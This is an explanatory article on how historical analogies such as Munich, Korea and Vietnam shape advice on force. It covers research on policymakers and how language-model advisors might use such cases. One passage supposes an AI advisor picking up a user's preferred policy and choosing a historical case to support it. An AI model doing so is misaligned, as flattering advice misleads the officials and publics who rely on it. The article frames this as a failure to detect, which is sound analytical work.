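# How AI advisors use disputed historical analogies when advising on force and escalation

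## What a historical analogy does in advice on the use of force

A historical analogy is an argument that compares a present situation with a past event and uses the past event to draw a conclusion about the present. Leaders and their advisers often argue this way when they consider force. To oppose a concession to an armed rival, they might cite the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Nazi Germany take part of Czechoslovakia a year before the Second World War. They might cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 if they fear escalation to nuclear war. Historians disagree about what many such events show.

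Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text, now take part in this kind of work. An AI advisor is a language model that someone asks to assess a situation and recommend a course of action. Like a human adviser, it can base its answer on a past case. It then matters which case the model picked, whether the case fits, whether the answer mentions that scholars disagree about it, and whether the recommendation would have been different without it. Researchers have tested some of these points, often on tasks unrelated to war, but no study known so far scores all of them on advice about force.

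### The parts of an analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the form of the argument. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. In a crisis, the source is the past event, the target is the present situation, and Q is usually what the concession, threat or attack led to. The premises can both be true and the conclusion still false.

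The economist John Maynard Keynes divided an analogy into three parts. The positive analogy is the known likenesses between the source and the target, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is whatever is true of the source but still unknown for the target. In a crisis, the neutral analogy is large and usually includes the adversary's intentions.

An argument from analogy can list many similarities and still be weak. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that they might well be inhabited. The similarities were real, but Reid had no account of how a moon or a rotation produces living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his argument as its example of very weak support.

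An adviser who draws a historical analogy also turns the outcome of the past case into a rule, such as "appeasement invites war", and applies it to the current choice. Once public debate has attached a short moral like this to an event, it is the event's popular lesson. It is often unclear how much weight the adviser means the analogy to have. "This could be another Munich" may mean that the likeness raises the probability of a wider war, or only that the possibility deserves a closer look.

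### Ukraine and Munich

Since 2025, US President Donald Trump has pressed for a peace in which Ukraine gives up land to Russia, and opponents have compared this to the 1938 Munich agreement. In April 2025, the chairs of the foreign affairs committees of eight European parliaments urged Trump to end "the policy of appeasement", according to Small Wars Journal. RealClearWorld's *A Second Munich in Alaska?* (2025), written just before Trump's August summit with Vladimir Putin, called the terms "Munich-like" because Ukraine would cede its most defensible ground.

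In *Appeasement Only Invites Aggression*, Sheremeta (2026) asks why a concession would satisfy Putin when one did not satisfy Hitler. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed that Hitler could take the Sudetenland, Czechoslovakia's fortified border region, hoping this would satisfy him. German troops occupied Prague in March 1939, and in September Germany invaded Poland, starting the war that the concession was supposed to prevent.

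Paul du Quenoy, who favours a settlement, rejects the Munich comparison in *Why a Peace Agreement in Ukraine is Not a New Munich* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2025). He concedes several similarities before turning to the differences, so his essay contains most of the material for a side-by-side comparison.

| | Czechoslovakia, 1938 | Ukraine, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness: the threat | A much stronger neighbour under an authoritarian ruler claims territory | The same |
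| Likeness: outside powers | Britain and France fear a larger war | The United States and Europe fear a larger war |
| Likeness: the land | Fortified mountains | Ukraine's most defensible ground, on some proposed terms |
| Difference: nuclear weapons | Germany has none | Russia has the world's largest arsenal |
| Difference: alliances | Defence treaties with France and the Soviet Union | No defence treaty |
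| Difference: fighting | Czechoslovakia yields without a shot | Ukraine has fought a full-scale invasion since 2022 |
| Outcome | A wider war within a year | A wider war later (the conclusion) |

The last row follows from the others only if a good deal else is true:

1. The concession at Munich helped to cause the war of 1939 and did not merely come before it.
2. A refusal in 1938 would have turned out better.
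3. Putin wants more than the land on offer, or would come to want more once he had it.
4. Ceding the land would work on Moscow as it worked on Berlin, either by showing that the West will not fight or by removing defences that stand in the way of the next attack.
5. None of the differences breaks that chain.
6. Whatever Ukraine and its supporters would do instead has better prospects than the concession.

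People who say "this is Munich" rarely spell out which differences they are treating as unimportant. *Another Munich crisis?* (The Strategist, 2025) argues that anyone who compares Ukraine to Munich has decided it is unimportant that Russia has nuclear weapons and Germany had none. The article grants that this view can be defended, but says it is much harder to defend than the bare statement that Ukraine is in a Munich-like situation.

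The differences do not all bear on the same condition. Russia's nuclear arsenal is poor evidence of the extent of Putin's ambitions, so it barely affects condition 3, but it matters a great deal to condition 6. As du Quenoy observes, Britain and France risked only a conventional war in 1938. A reader can believe that Putin would come back for more and still think it too dangerous to refuse him. The arsenal could also be a reason to refuse him, since an aggressor whom nobody dares to fight may find the next demand easier to make.

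The years of fighting are relevant to condition 4. Germany took the Sudetenland without fighting, whereas Russia has suffered heavy casualties and isolation, and du Quenoy doubts that Putin would resume the war any time soon. That is a fair point about resolve, but it doesn't address territory, because an army that has given up its fortified positions is easier to attack whatever the attacker's earlier losses. Whether Ukraine would give up such positions depends on the terms. Du Quenoy has in mind an armistice along the front line with no formal cession, while RealClearWorld describes a withdrawal from parts of Donetsk and Luhansk that Ukraine still held. These are different target cases, and Munich fits the withdrawal better.

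Alliances are also relevant to condition 4. According to du Quenoy, Hitler saw France and the Soviet Union abandon their treaties with Czechoslovakia and assumed that the British and French guarantees to Poland were equally worthless. Nobody has given Ukraine a comparable guarantee, so a settlement there would give Moscow less reason to doubt NATO's promises to its own members.

### What people dispute when they dispute an analogy

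The conditions above belong to different arguments, which need different evidence. Conditions 1 and 2 concern what happened in 1938 and why. Historians use archival records to argue about this, and their judgments of appeasement range from folly to a sensible postponement of a war Britain was not ready to fight.

People who agree on the history can still disagree on the lesson. The events of 1938 and 1939 are compatible with "never concede territory to a dictator", "never give up defensible ground", and "never abandon one ally while promising to protect the next". Applied to Ukraine, the rule about dictators excludes nearly any deal in which Russia gains land. The rule about ground would permit an armistice on the present front line, and the rule about allies hardly applies until someone offers Ukraine a security guarantee.

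Adding a second source case can make this sort of dispute plain. *A tale of two buildings*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), uses Munich to illustrate the danger of doing too little and Vietnam to illustrate the danger of doing too much. It adds that American policymakers went into Vietnam in the 1960s partly because they were determined not to repeat Munich. The essay then discusses Trump's 28-point plan of late 2025. Ukraine's foreign minister had told his European counterparts that no plan would work "if it is based on appeasement of the aggressor". Drawing on Vietnam, the essay advises Europeans to try to improve the plan instead of undermining it. It also acknowledges that people living through a crisis rarely know which of the two cases applies.

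Whether the case fits the present is a further question, and conditions 3 to 5 depend on the answer. An expert on the 1930s has no special authority here, because the relevant evidence is about Putin's aims, the state of the Russian army and the terms being offered. Much of that evidence is secret or does not exist.

These distinctions affect what an adviser should disclose. Suppose an adviser notes that historians disagree about Chamberlain's motives, then tells Ukraine to refuse all terms because dictators always come back for more. The adviser has disclosed a real dispute, but the advice depends on a different one, about whether dictators always do this. The Strategist suggests that anyone tempted by an analogy ask what new evidence would make it implausible. Someone who can answer has at least identified the claim their argument depends on.

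### Surface and structural similarity

Two situations have surface similarity when they share visible features such as actors and places, and structural similarity when similar causal relations produced their outcomes. Sheremeta gives an example of structural similarity without surface similarity. At school, an older boy demanded money from him. He paid in the hope of being left alone, and the boy came back and demanded more. The story has no dictator or treaty, but it has the relations that Sheremeta sees in Munich: a demand, a payment meant to end the demands, and a larger demand. A meeting of European leaders in Munich to settle a fishing quota would have only surface similarity. It would involve the same city and some of the same countries, but nothing about 1938 would help to predict what happens next.

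People tend to recall past cases that resemble the present one on the surface. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reviews the experiments. In early studies, people memorised a set of stories and were later given new problems. They mostly recalled stories that looked like the new problem rather than stories with a similar underlying structure. Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary thinking, and they showed that people produce many more analogies when trying to persuade someone. But those people might have been inventing analogies, not remembering them. Trench and Minervino therefore used popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that their participants had already seen. They gave participants a scenario that ran parallel to a film and asked for a persuasive analogy. When the scenario also looked like the film, 70 percent of participants used the film, compared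 with 30 percent when it did not.

This is less of a problem than it sounds, because in ordinary life things that look alike often do work alike, and Gentner notes that experts are better at recalling purely structural matches. However, in *Seeing the past in the present*, a study by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, 42 political science students recommended how to resolve an invented international crisis, and irrelevant similarities between the crisis and well-known historical events influenced their recommendations.

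Distinguishing superficial similarities from causal ones requires an argument about causes. Du Quenoy calls the parallels he lists "surface similarities", but they include Western governments' fear that intervening would start a larger war, which was arguably one of the main causes of the outcome in 1938. Calling a similarity superficial implies that it did not help cause the outcome, and that claim needs as much support as the claim that it did.

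### How a language model arrives at advice

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous quantity of writing, including web pages, books and code. Some accounts of the past are far more common in that writing than others. Speeches, columns and comments in which Munich simply means weakness must greatly outnumber specialist articles on British rearmament in 1938. A model trained on all of it will probably produce the popular lesson more readily than the specialist's qualification. This is an inference from the method of training, and tests are needed to show how far it holds for advice about a crisis.

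Developers then train the model further by having people compare or score answers and adjusting the model to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters may reward a fluent, confident parallel, or they may reward caution and a list of caveats, so this training could make a model's use of history more confident or more cautious. Developers also train models on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and programming, but an interpretation of Munich can't be checked in this way. The advice also depends on the question and on any documents that the user or the surrounding software supplies.

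### Where governments already use language models

Official and press accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe wide use of AI models for analysis and planning, most of it American. None describes a model advising a head of government on whether to go to war, or reproduces an answer in which a model used a past case to support its advice.

The broadest use is office work. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers its staff several commercial models, in December 2025. By the end of August 2026, the platform had more than 1.7 million users, according to MeriTalk. On August 31, the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT for unclassified work, including planning and policy.

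Intelligence analysis is closer to advice on the use of force. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had for the first time used AI to generate an intelligence report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement and adds that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that AI "coworkers" to help analysts draft key judgments were still a plan when Ellis spoke.

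In March 2025 the Pentagon contracted for Thunderforge, a system for military planning that combines language models with simulations. Defense One (2025) reported that it would help the US commands for Europe and the Indo-Pacific with campaign development and strategic assessment. By June the Indo-Pacific command was about to try it in a large annual exercise, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO, also lists a project for AI agents that would support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but the listing doesn't show that the agents are in use.

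The Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets in the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven is the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting, and its language model at the time was Anthropic's Claude. Claude's own role is less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battle scenarios. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says that Claude did not recommend targets directly and worked more like an interface to Maven's other parts. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the details are not public and infers Claude's place in Maven from earlier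 deployments.

Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that such models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Human advisers draw on precedents for these tasks. The US Air Force already uses software tools to explore courses of action, its head of studies and analysis, Eliahu Niewood, said in November 2026. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) also quotes Niewood on a possible next step, which is to use AI personas of commanders to bring the fog of war into the games.

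## What research on policymakers found about reasoning by analogy

Most of what researchers know about historical analogies in advice on force comes from studies of people. Much of it concerns the decisions that took the United States into a ground war in Vietnam in 1965. The most detailed account is *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. Khong studied the private memoranda and meeting notes of President Lyndon Johnson's administration and interviewed several of the officials to learn how their comparisons with earlier wars had affected their decisions.

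### Six tasks

Khong argues that an analogy helps a decision-maker do six things: define the situation, judge the stakes, find a possible response, and judge each option's chance of success, morality and dangers. In 1965 many officials found answers on all six points by comparing Vietnam with the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, in which the United States had defended South Korea against an invasion from the communist North.

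| Task | What officials took from Korea |
|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist state is attacking its neighbour, so this is not a civil war |
| Judge the stakes | High, because aggression spreads if nobody opposes it |
| Suggest a response | Send American forces |
| Judge the chance of success | Good, since South Korea survived |
| Judge the morality | Right, because it defends a victim of aggression |
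| Judge the danger | China may enter the war, as it did in 1950 |

Separating the tasks helps because an analogy can be sound for one and poor for another. Someone could accept the Korean War as a fair guide to the danger from China and still reject it as a description of South Vietnam, where most of the communist fighters in early 1965 were southerners.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu in 1965

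By the start of 1965, South Vietnam's government was losing to communist insurgents whom North Vietnam directed and supplied. Johnson decided in February to bomb the North steadily and in July to send large ground forces to the South. A common explanation is containment, the American policy of stopping the spread of communism. Khong objects that containment explains why officials acted in Vietnam but not why they chose these measures, since they had several options and most would have served that purpose.

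For the air war, Johnson's administration had debated whether to continue occasional reprisals, bomb hard and at once, or raise the pressure slowly, and Johnson chose to raise it slowly. In July the options ranged from withdrawal to massive bombing of the North. Between these, Johnson could keep American forces at their current strength, send the troops the commanders wanted, or send those troops while also calling up the reserves and putting the country on a war footing. He sent the troops without calling up the reserves.

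Khong thinks the analogy with the Korean War explains both choices. Intervention had saved South Korea, so officials expected it to work again in Vietnam. But in late 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea toward the Chinese border, China sent in several hundred thousand troops. Officials with Korea in mind therefore wanted to save South Vietnam without provoking China, which counted against both withdrawal and the harshest forms of attack.

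The Munich analogy shaped how Johnson saw the stakes in Vietnam. While deliberating over the war, he wrote in a private note, "To give in = another Munich. If not here—then Thailand." Khong (2021) adds in *Beware of Munich* that Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich but failed to persuade him. The analogy gave Johnson a reason not to yield but no guidance on how many troops to send or what to bomb, so Khong gives the Korean War analogy the larger part in explaining the form of the war.

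George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred to compare Vietnam with France's war in Indochina. In 1954 Vietnamese communist forces had besieged and captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and France gave up the war. Ball concluded that a Western army could not win a guerrilla war there and that the United States should cut its losses. He had also argued against the comparison with Korea. In October 1964 he wrote that the United States had a United Nations mandate in Korea, broad support from other countries and a stable local government to defend, and that the war there had begun with an open invasion, but that none of this was true of South Vietnam.

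Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, answered the French comparison in a June 1965 memorandum. France had been a colonial power and deeply divided at home, Bundy wrote, while the United States was helping a people who had asked for help. Those differences are real, but they don't obviously bear on Ball's point, which was about whether foreign troops can beat guerrillas. Ball's own list of differences between Korea and Vietnam did not change the administration's course. Defense One's *Cognitive Science Helps Explain How We Blunder Into War* (2018), which discusses Brian VanDeMark's history of the Vietnam decisions, points to a difference that Ball had not listed and officials also missed. China and Vietnam were old enemies, which should have made it harder to treat Hanoi as an arm of Beijing.

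### Why the same few events keep coming up

In 1965, the Korean War had been over for only twelve years. Dean Rusk, Johnson's secretary of state, had been the State Department's senior official for East Asia when it began. Two earlier books, by the political scientist Robert Jervis and the historian Ernest May, explain why a recent war that officials experienced themselves influences policymakers so strongly.

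*Parallels, prescience and the past* (Mumford, 2015) picks out several explanations from Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) for which past events policymakers draw on. Politicians draw on what they experienced first-hand. An event can also mark a whole generation, as Vietnam marked Americans who became politically aware in the 1970s. Governments and armies tend to look to the last war they fought because they are trying to learn from it. Mumford adds events notorious enough for every generation to know them, such as Munich.

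None of this makes an event a good guide. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) quotes at length Jervis's argument that people remember how an event turned out but pay little attention to what caused the outcome, so the lessons they draw are superficial and too general. Jervis adds that they don't compare several past cases before settling on one. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* says that people mistake the salient features of an event for the significant ones.

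May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) found that policymakers take the first comparison that comes to mind and do not test whether it applies. In one of its cases, President Harry Truman was flying back to Washington in June 1950 after North Korea's invasion of the South. He thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, which Japan, Italy and Germany had taken in the 1930s while the democracies stood by. Fifteen years later, Johnson's officials used Korea to interpret Vietnam. They drew on the lesson of the 1930s both directly and through Truman's interpretation of Korea.

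Anthony Eden is an even clearer example of first-hand experience. He had resigned as Britain's foreign secretary in February 1938 in a dispute over how to deal with Mussolini. As prime minister in 1956, he faced Egypt's President Nasser, who had taken over the Suez Canal. Eden wrote to President Eisenhower that the takeover was the opening move in a plan to drive the West out of the Arab world. In the letter, which Mumford quotes, Eden anticipated the reply that it might be better to wait until Nasser's intentions were clear, and wrote that this argument had prevailed in 1936. If his comparison was right, waiting for evidence was a mistake. An analogy that discourages people from gathering the evidence that could refute it deserves extra suspicion, though Eden's reasoning would have been sound against Hitler.

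The Vietnam War later had the opposite effect on American officers. Colin Powell, who served there and later chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that many officers of his generation vowed never again to accept a half-hearted war. *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy* (Record, 1998) connects that vow to the six tests for sending troops into combat that Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger set out in 1984. They included vital interests, clear objectives, reasonable assurance of public support and force only as a last resort. Record observes that the Second World War is the only American war that would have passed all six, so tests drawn from one lost war would also have excluded wars the country won.

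People who agree on which historical case is relevant can draw different lessons from it. In the days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush was irritated that everyone was thinking of the 1991 Gulf War, which had been short. He thought of Vietnam and worried about losing the public's support. According to Mumford, who draws on Bob Woodward's reporting, Powell also thought of Vietnam, as a war without a strategic plan, and Donald Rumsfeld saw it as a reason never to pause the bombing.

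Policymakers can also find analogies through deliberate study, but they seem to do so rarely. The Strategist lists study as one of four sources of analogies, along with tradition, memory and experience, and gives President John F. Kennedy as the exception. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy drew on Barbara Tuchman's history of how Europe went to war in 1914. Officials seldom have time for that kind of reading, so most of their analogies come from memory and experience.

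Surveys suggest that lived experience also affects which analogies ordinary citizens choose. In *Comparing Iraq to Vietnam*, Schuman and Corning asked people in five American states in December 2004 and July 2005 whether the war in Iraq was more like Vietnam or the Second World War. People who had been alive during the Vietnam War were more likely to choose Vietnam, although many younger people chose it too. Jervis's reasons cannot apply directly to a language model, which has no lived experience, but it learned from text written by people to whom they did apply.

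### Experiments on irrelevant cues and selective histories

Case studies like Khong's and May's cannot show what Truman or Johnson would have done if they had been thinking of a different war. Researchers can test the effect of changing the analogy in experiments that hold everything else constant, but these experiments use students and invented crises.

In *Seeing the past in the present*, the 42 political science students read about essentially the same crisis, in which a large country threatened a small one. Gilovich varied details that should have made no difference. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, refugees fled in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk. Although nobody had told the students that either war was relevant, those whose version echoed the Second World War recommended more forceful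 intervention than those whose version echoed Vietnam.

A study of 42 students and one crisis is weak evidence for a general law. Two other studies in the same paper make inexperience a slightly less likely explanation for the result. Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches, who judge players as part of their job, to rate hypothetical players. They gave higher ratings when the description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

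Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, studied how people use a historical case that someone else has given them, whereas the students in Gilovich's experiment had to find one themselves, if they consciously used one at all. They divide reasoning by analogy into four steps: finding a source, matching its elements to those of the present situation, drawing conclusions from the match, and checking those conclusions against what people know about the present. Their experiments concern the matching step. In the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, after Iraq's President Saddam Hussein had invaded Kuwait, American supporters of war compared Hussein to Hitler. It was less clear who President George H. W. Bush was supposed to be. He could be Winston Churchill, who called early for resistance, which would make the America of 1991 the Britain of 1940, or Franklin Roosevelt,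 which would match America with the America of Roosevelt's time.

On January 17 and 18, 1991, as the air war began, 122 students at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to match the people and countries in the Gulf War with counterparts from the Second World War. Many knew too little about the earlier war to do this, and 41 of them offered no match for Bush, the United States or both. Spellman and Holyoak concentrated on the 42 students whose answers showed basic knowledge. Of these, 21 matched Bush with Roosevelt and the United States with itself, 13 matched Bush with Churchill and the United States with Britain, and only 8 mixed the pairs. The choice also affected how students matched other countries. Among those who named a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, half of the students who had matched the United States with itself chose Britain, while none of those who had matched the United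 States with Britain did.

The second experiment shows how easily an accurate text can change which historical leader people match with a current one. Between February 13 and March 15, 1991, another 76 students first read one of four three-paragraph histories of the Second World War, all true but with different emphases. One emphasized Churchill and Britain's part in the fighting, and another emphasized Roosevelt and the supplies that America sent. Spellman and Holyoak could classify the answers of 50 students. Among those who kept leader and country together, 11 readers of the Roosevelt-and-America version matched Bush with Roosevelt and 1 with Churchill, while 2 readers of the Churchill-and-Britain version matched him with Roosevelt and 11 with Churchill. The other two versions were meant to separate the leader from the country, for instance by stressing Churchill but also American supplies,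 and this mostly did not work. Across all four versions, 88 percent of the classified answers kept leader and country together.

Spellman and Holyoak did not ask anyone what the United States should do, so getting from their matching results to advice takes a small inference. Britain declared war when Germany invaded Poland, while the United States stayed out for another two years, until Japan attacked it. "Saddam is Hitler" can therefore give the United States either Britain's role or its own earlier one, and a brief selection of true facts was enough to change which role students gave it. A background paper given to an AI advisor might have the same effect, but this experiment cannot show that.

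### Experiments on persuading the public

The Strategist's article on Munich and Ukraine cites a February 2025 study that found a historical analogy can shift opinion towards a policy by about 7 percent. The article does not name the study, but the figure matches the paper by Blair and colleagues, whose draft is dated December 16, 2024. They ran three survey experiments on 4,444 Americans. Respondents read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response to it. Within each scenario, only the justification for the response varied.

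In the first experiment, 1,166 people read a scenario in which China either invaded Taiwan or built a military base in Panama. Some read that the president defended a strong military response over Taiwan by citing Munich, or a naval blockade of the base by citing the Cuban missile crisis. The others read no justification. In the second experiment, with 1,809 people, the president cited the Bosnian War to justify intervening in Myanmar, and either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War to justify bombing Iran's nuclear sites rather than trying to overthrow its government. The third, with 1,469 people, reused the Taiwan scenario and added two rival justifications, in which the president relied on either "gut" feeling or the advice of experts from the Defense and State Departments.

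On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points compared with no justification. It raised expectations of success by 7.8 points and the belief that benefits outweighed costs by 5.8. The share who saw a moral obligation to intervene rose by 4.6 points, but this effect was significant only for Munich. These judgments resemble those in Khong's account. The largest effect was a 14.2-point rise in positive views of the president's own qualities, such as competence, intelligence and knowledge of history, which Khong's six tasks leave out. People may give an AI advisor similar credit for mentioning a past war, but these experiments did not test advice from AI.

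The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no significant effect, perhaps because they argued against the option the president had rejected and did not directly support the one he or she chose. The Munich analogy was more persuasive than an appeal to gut feeling and about as persuasive as citing experts' advice. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), adds that the other justifications affect opinion in similar ways. A good part of the 7.4-point average effect may therefore come from giving people any reason, rather than a historical one.

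A second study, *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), found even less effect. It used excerpts from Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky's speeches to foreign audiences after the Russian invasion of 2022. Zelensky reminded Americans of Pearl Harbor and September 11, the British of the Second World War, and Germans and Israelis of the Holocaust. The excerpts stirred the expected emotions in all four countries, but they increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little. Blair and colleagues tested a president defending a decision to the president's own public, while Zelensky was a foreign leader asking for help in a war that respondents had already heard a lot about. Given these results, it isn't safe to assume a similar 7-point effect in every setting.

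### Do leaders reason from analogies or decorate with them?

Much of this evidence could also be explained by leaders deciding first and looking for a past case afterwards. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, tested whether the Munich and Vietnam analogies shaped the decisions of members of Congress. They concluded that ideology and party had determined the choices, and that the analogies were mostly justifications after the fact. Mumford thinks this use of analogies has grown worse since 2001. Supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein to Hitler, while opponents compared the war to Vietnam.

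The survey by Schuman and Corning shows the same division among citizens. Vietnam was the better comparison for Iraq according to 84 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and others, and 41 percent of Republicans. Politics is more likely to have influenced the choice of analogy than the other way around, because most people had picked a party long before the invasion. People who remembered Vietnam were also more inclined to choose it, so politics does not explain everything.

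In *Analogies at War*, Khong answers the objection that officials used analogies only to justify the war. Johnson's officials used the same analogies in secret memoranda and closed meetings, where they had no public to persuade. Johnson's note about Munich and Thailand is stronger evidence, because only he read it. Khong also relies on the details of what officials decided. They took from Korea both the lesson that they must resist and a warning about China, and they limited the war because of that warning. Officials who only wanted an excuse for war would not usually choose an analogy that restricted how they could fight it.

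The first part of the reply is weaker than it looks, because a secret memorandum still has an audience. Ball and Bundy were each trying to persuade the president, and both had reason to pick the war that suited their case. Bundy's careful list of differences between France and the United States is what we would expect if he had already decided that the French case must not apply. Someone may also write a private note to feel better about a decision they have already half made.

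The argument from detail is stronger, but domestic politics is a serious alternative explanation. Record thinks Johnson's fear of a backlash for "losing" South Vietnam did as much to cause the war as any other factor. Another familiar explanation is that Johnson kept the reserves at home to protect a programme of social reform, which a national mobilisation might have stopped. If so, one of the details Khong wants to explain can be explained without an analogy. Domestic politics does less to explain why Johnson was so careful about China. Officials could have feared China simply because it borders Vietnam and had issued threats, but Korea was their reason for believing that such threats might be serious.

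Gilovich assigned the versions of the crisis, so the students could not have picked the boxcars or the boats to suit a view they already held. The cues still affected what they recommended, so reminders of the past can change a judgment about force. The experiment does not show that reminders of Korea changed Johnson's judgment.

Khong's reply therefore refutes the strong form of the objection, that policymakers use analogies only for speeches. It does not establish how much the analogy with Korea affected the 1965 decisions, and probably nothing could, because nobody can rerun July 1965 with officials who had never heard of Korea. Researchers can run the same crisis many times with a language model, with and without a past case, so they can directly test the question that Khong had to argue from archives.

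### Six failures and their signs

The research describes mistakes in people's reasoning, but someone reading advice sees only the advice. Each failure below is therefore paired with a sign that a reader can check for in an answer, or in a set of answers to slightly different questions. The signs are adapted from research on human policymakers and students, which cannot show how often language models fail in the same ways. Advice that involves one of these failures can still be right, because a badly chosen analogy can happen to point to a sensible policy. Neustadt and May later designed working procedures to prevent several of these mistakes.

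1. First case to mind. The adviser uses the past event that is easiest to recall, as May found policymakers doing. The sign is that the answer gives no reason for preferring this event to others. Across many questions, the same famous event turns up for crises that have little in common.

2. Surface match. The comparison relies on features that played no part in the outcome, like the boxcars in Gilovich's experiment. The sign is an answer that lists shared places, actors or types of ruler but no shared cause. In a test, changing an irrelevant detail changes the case or the recommendation.

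3. Single case. The adviser draws the conclusion from one event, however well chosen. The sign is that the answer mentions no second event, and in particular none in which a similar policy ended differently.

4. Ignored differences. The adviser leaves out a known difference that could change the outcome, as Johnson's officials did with Ball's points about Korea. The sign is that the difference is missing from the answer, or that the answer mentions it and then gives the same advice without explaining why it doesn't matter.

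5. Popular lesson taken as fact. The adviser treats the short moral of an event as something the event proved. The sign is a sentence such as "Munich showed that appeasement invites war" with no evidence about causes and, where historians disagree, no disclosure that they do.

6. Case chosen to suit a conclusion. The adviser settles on a policy, or picks up the user's preference, and then finds a past event to support it. A single answer rarely gives this away. The sign appears when someone asks again with the same facts and the opposite preference, and the answer swaps Munich for Vietnam.

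## What scholars dispute about the most cited cases

The popular lesson of a past crisis usually depends on a claim about what would have happened if leaders had acted differently, such as if Britain and France had refused Hitler's demands at Munich. Historians can learn from documents what leaders said, signed and ordered. Motives are harder to establish because the same letter can support two readings, and no document can show how a war over Czechoslovakia would have gone. Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* (2023) traces many disagreements about the 1930s to different assumptions about what other policies would have achieved.

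Scholars of July 1914, Cuba and Vietnam also agree on most of the events but argue about the motives. They argue most about the alternatives, which are what someone deciding whether to use force wants to know about.

### Munich 1938

Record judges that no event has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than the appeasement of Nazi Germany. The popular lesson, as summarised in Record's *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, includes the claim that Britain and France could have averted the European war by using force in 1936 or 1938.

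The charge against Chamberlain became popular in July 1940, just after the evacuation from Dunkirk. In *Guilty Men*, three journalists writing as "Cato" accused him and his colleagues of trusting Hitler and failing to rearm. Churchill gave the charge its lasting form in 1948, in the first volume of his history of the war. He claimed that Britain, France and the Soviet Union could "easily" have stopped Hitler in 1938. Because it waited, Britain had to fight in 1939 without a Soviet alliance and against a Germany that had absorbed Czechoslovakia's resources.

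Both books assume that Britain was strong enough to act differently, as Finney points out in *The Romance of Decline* (2000). Churchill was also defending his own record. According to Peden, the historian David Reynolds studied how Churchill wrote his book and found that omissions and careful phrasing made its might-have-beens more plausible.

Historians mostly accepted Churchill's account until 1961, when A. J. P. Taylor published *The Origins of the Second World War*. Taylor denied that Hitler had a programme for war. He called Munich "a triumph for all that was best and most enlightened in British life", which some readers have taken as praise and others as sarcasm. The fuller defence of Chamberlain came from historians now called revisionists, including Keith Robbins in 1968 and David Dilks and John Charmley in the 1980s. By then, a 1967 law had reduced the waiting period for access to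 most government papers from fifty years to thirty.

Revisionists argue that Chamberlain had few options. Britain faced Germany, Italy and Japan at once, with no dependable ally in Europe or across the Atlantic, and the self-governing dominions were wary of another European war. The Treasury expected Britain to win a long war by outlasting Germany economically, and feared that spending too much on arms too soon would lose that advantage. Ministers also expected much heavier bombing than Britain went on to suffer. In 1937 the Air Staff estimated that sixty days of air attack would kill 600,000 people in Britain. Air raids killed 23,767 in about 120 days between September and December 1940. But ministers had no better estimate in 1938, and a fair judgement of their choices has to start from the one they had.

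R. A. C. Parker accepted much of this in *Chamberlain and Appeasement* (1993) but still blamed Chamberlain. He argued that the constraints were real but left room for choice, and that Chamberlain chose conciliation every time. In Parker's view, Chamberlain could have rearmed on a larger scale and formed a close alliance with France that other states, including the Soviet Union, might have joined. Chamberlain rejected both because he thought them provocative and unnecessary. Parker concluded that this "probably stifled serious chances of preventing the Second World War". He went further in a later book, *Churchill and Appeasement*, declaring at the outset that Churchill could have prevented the war, as Kimball (2008) notes in a review.

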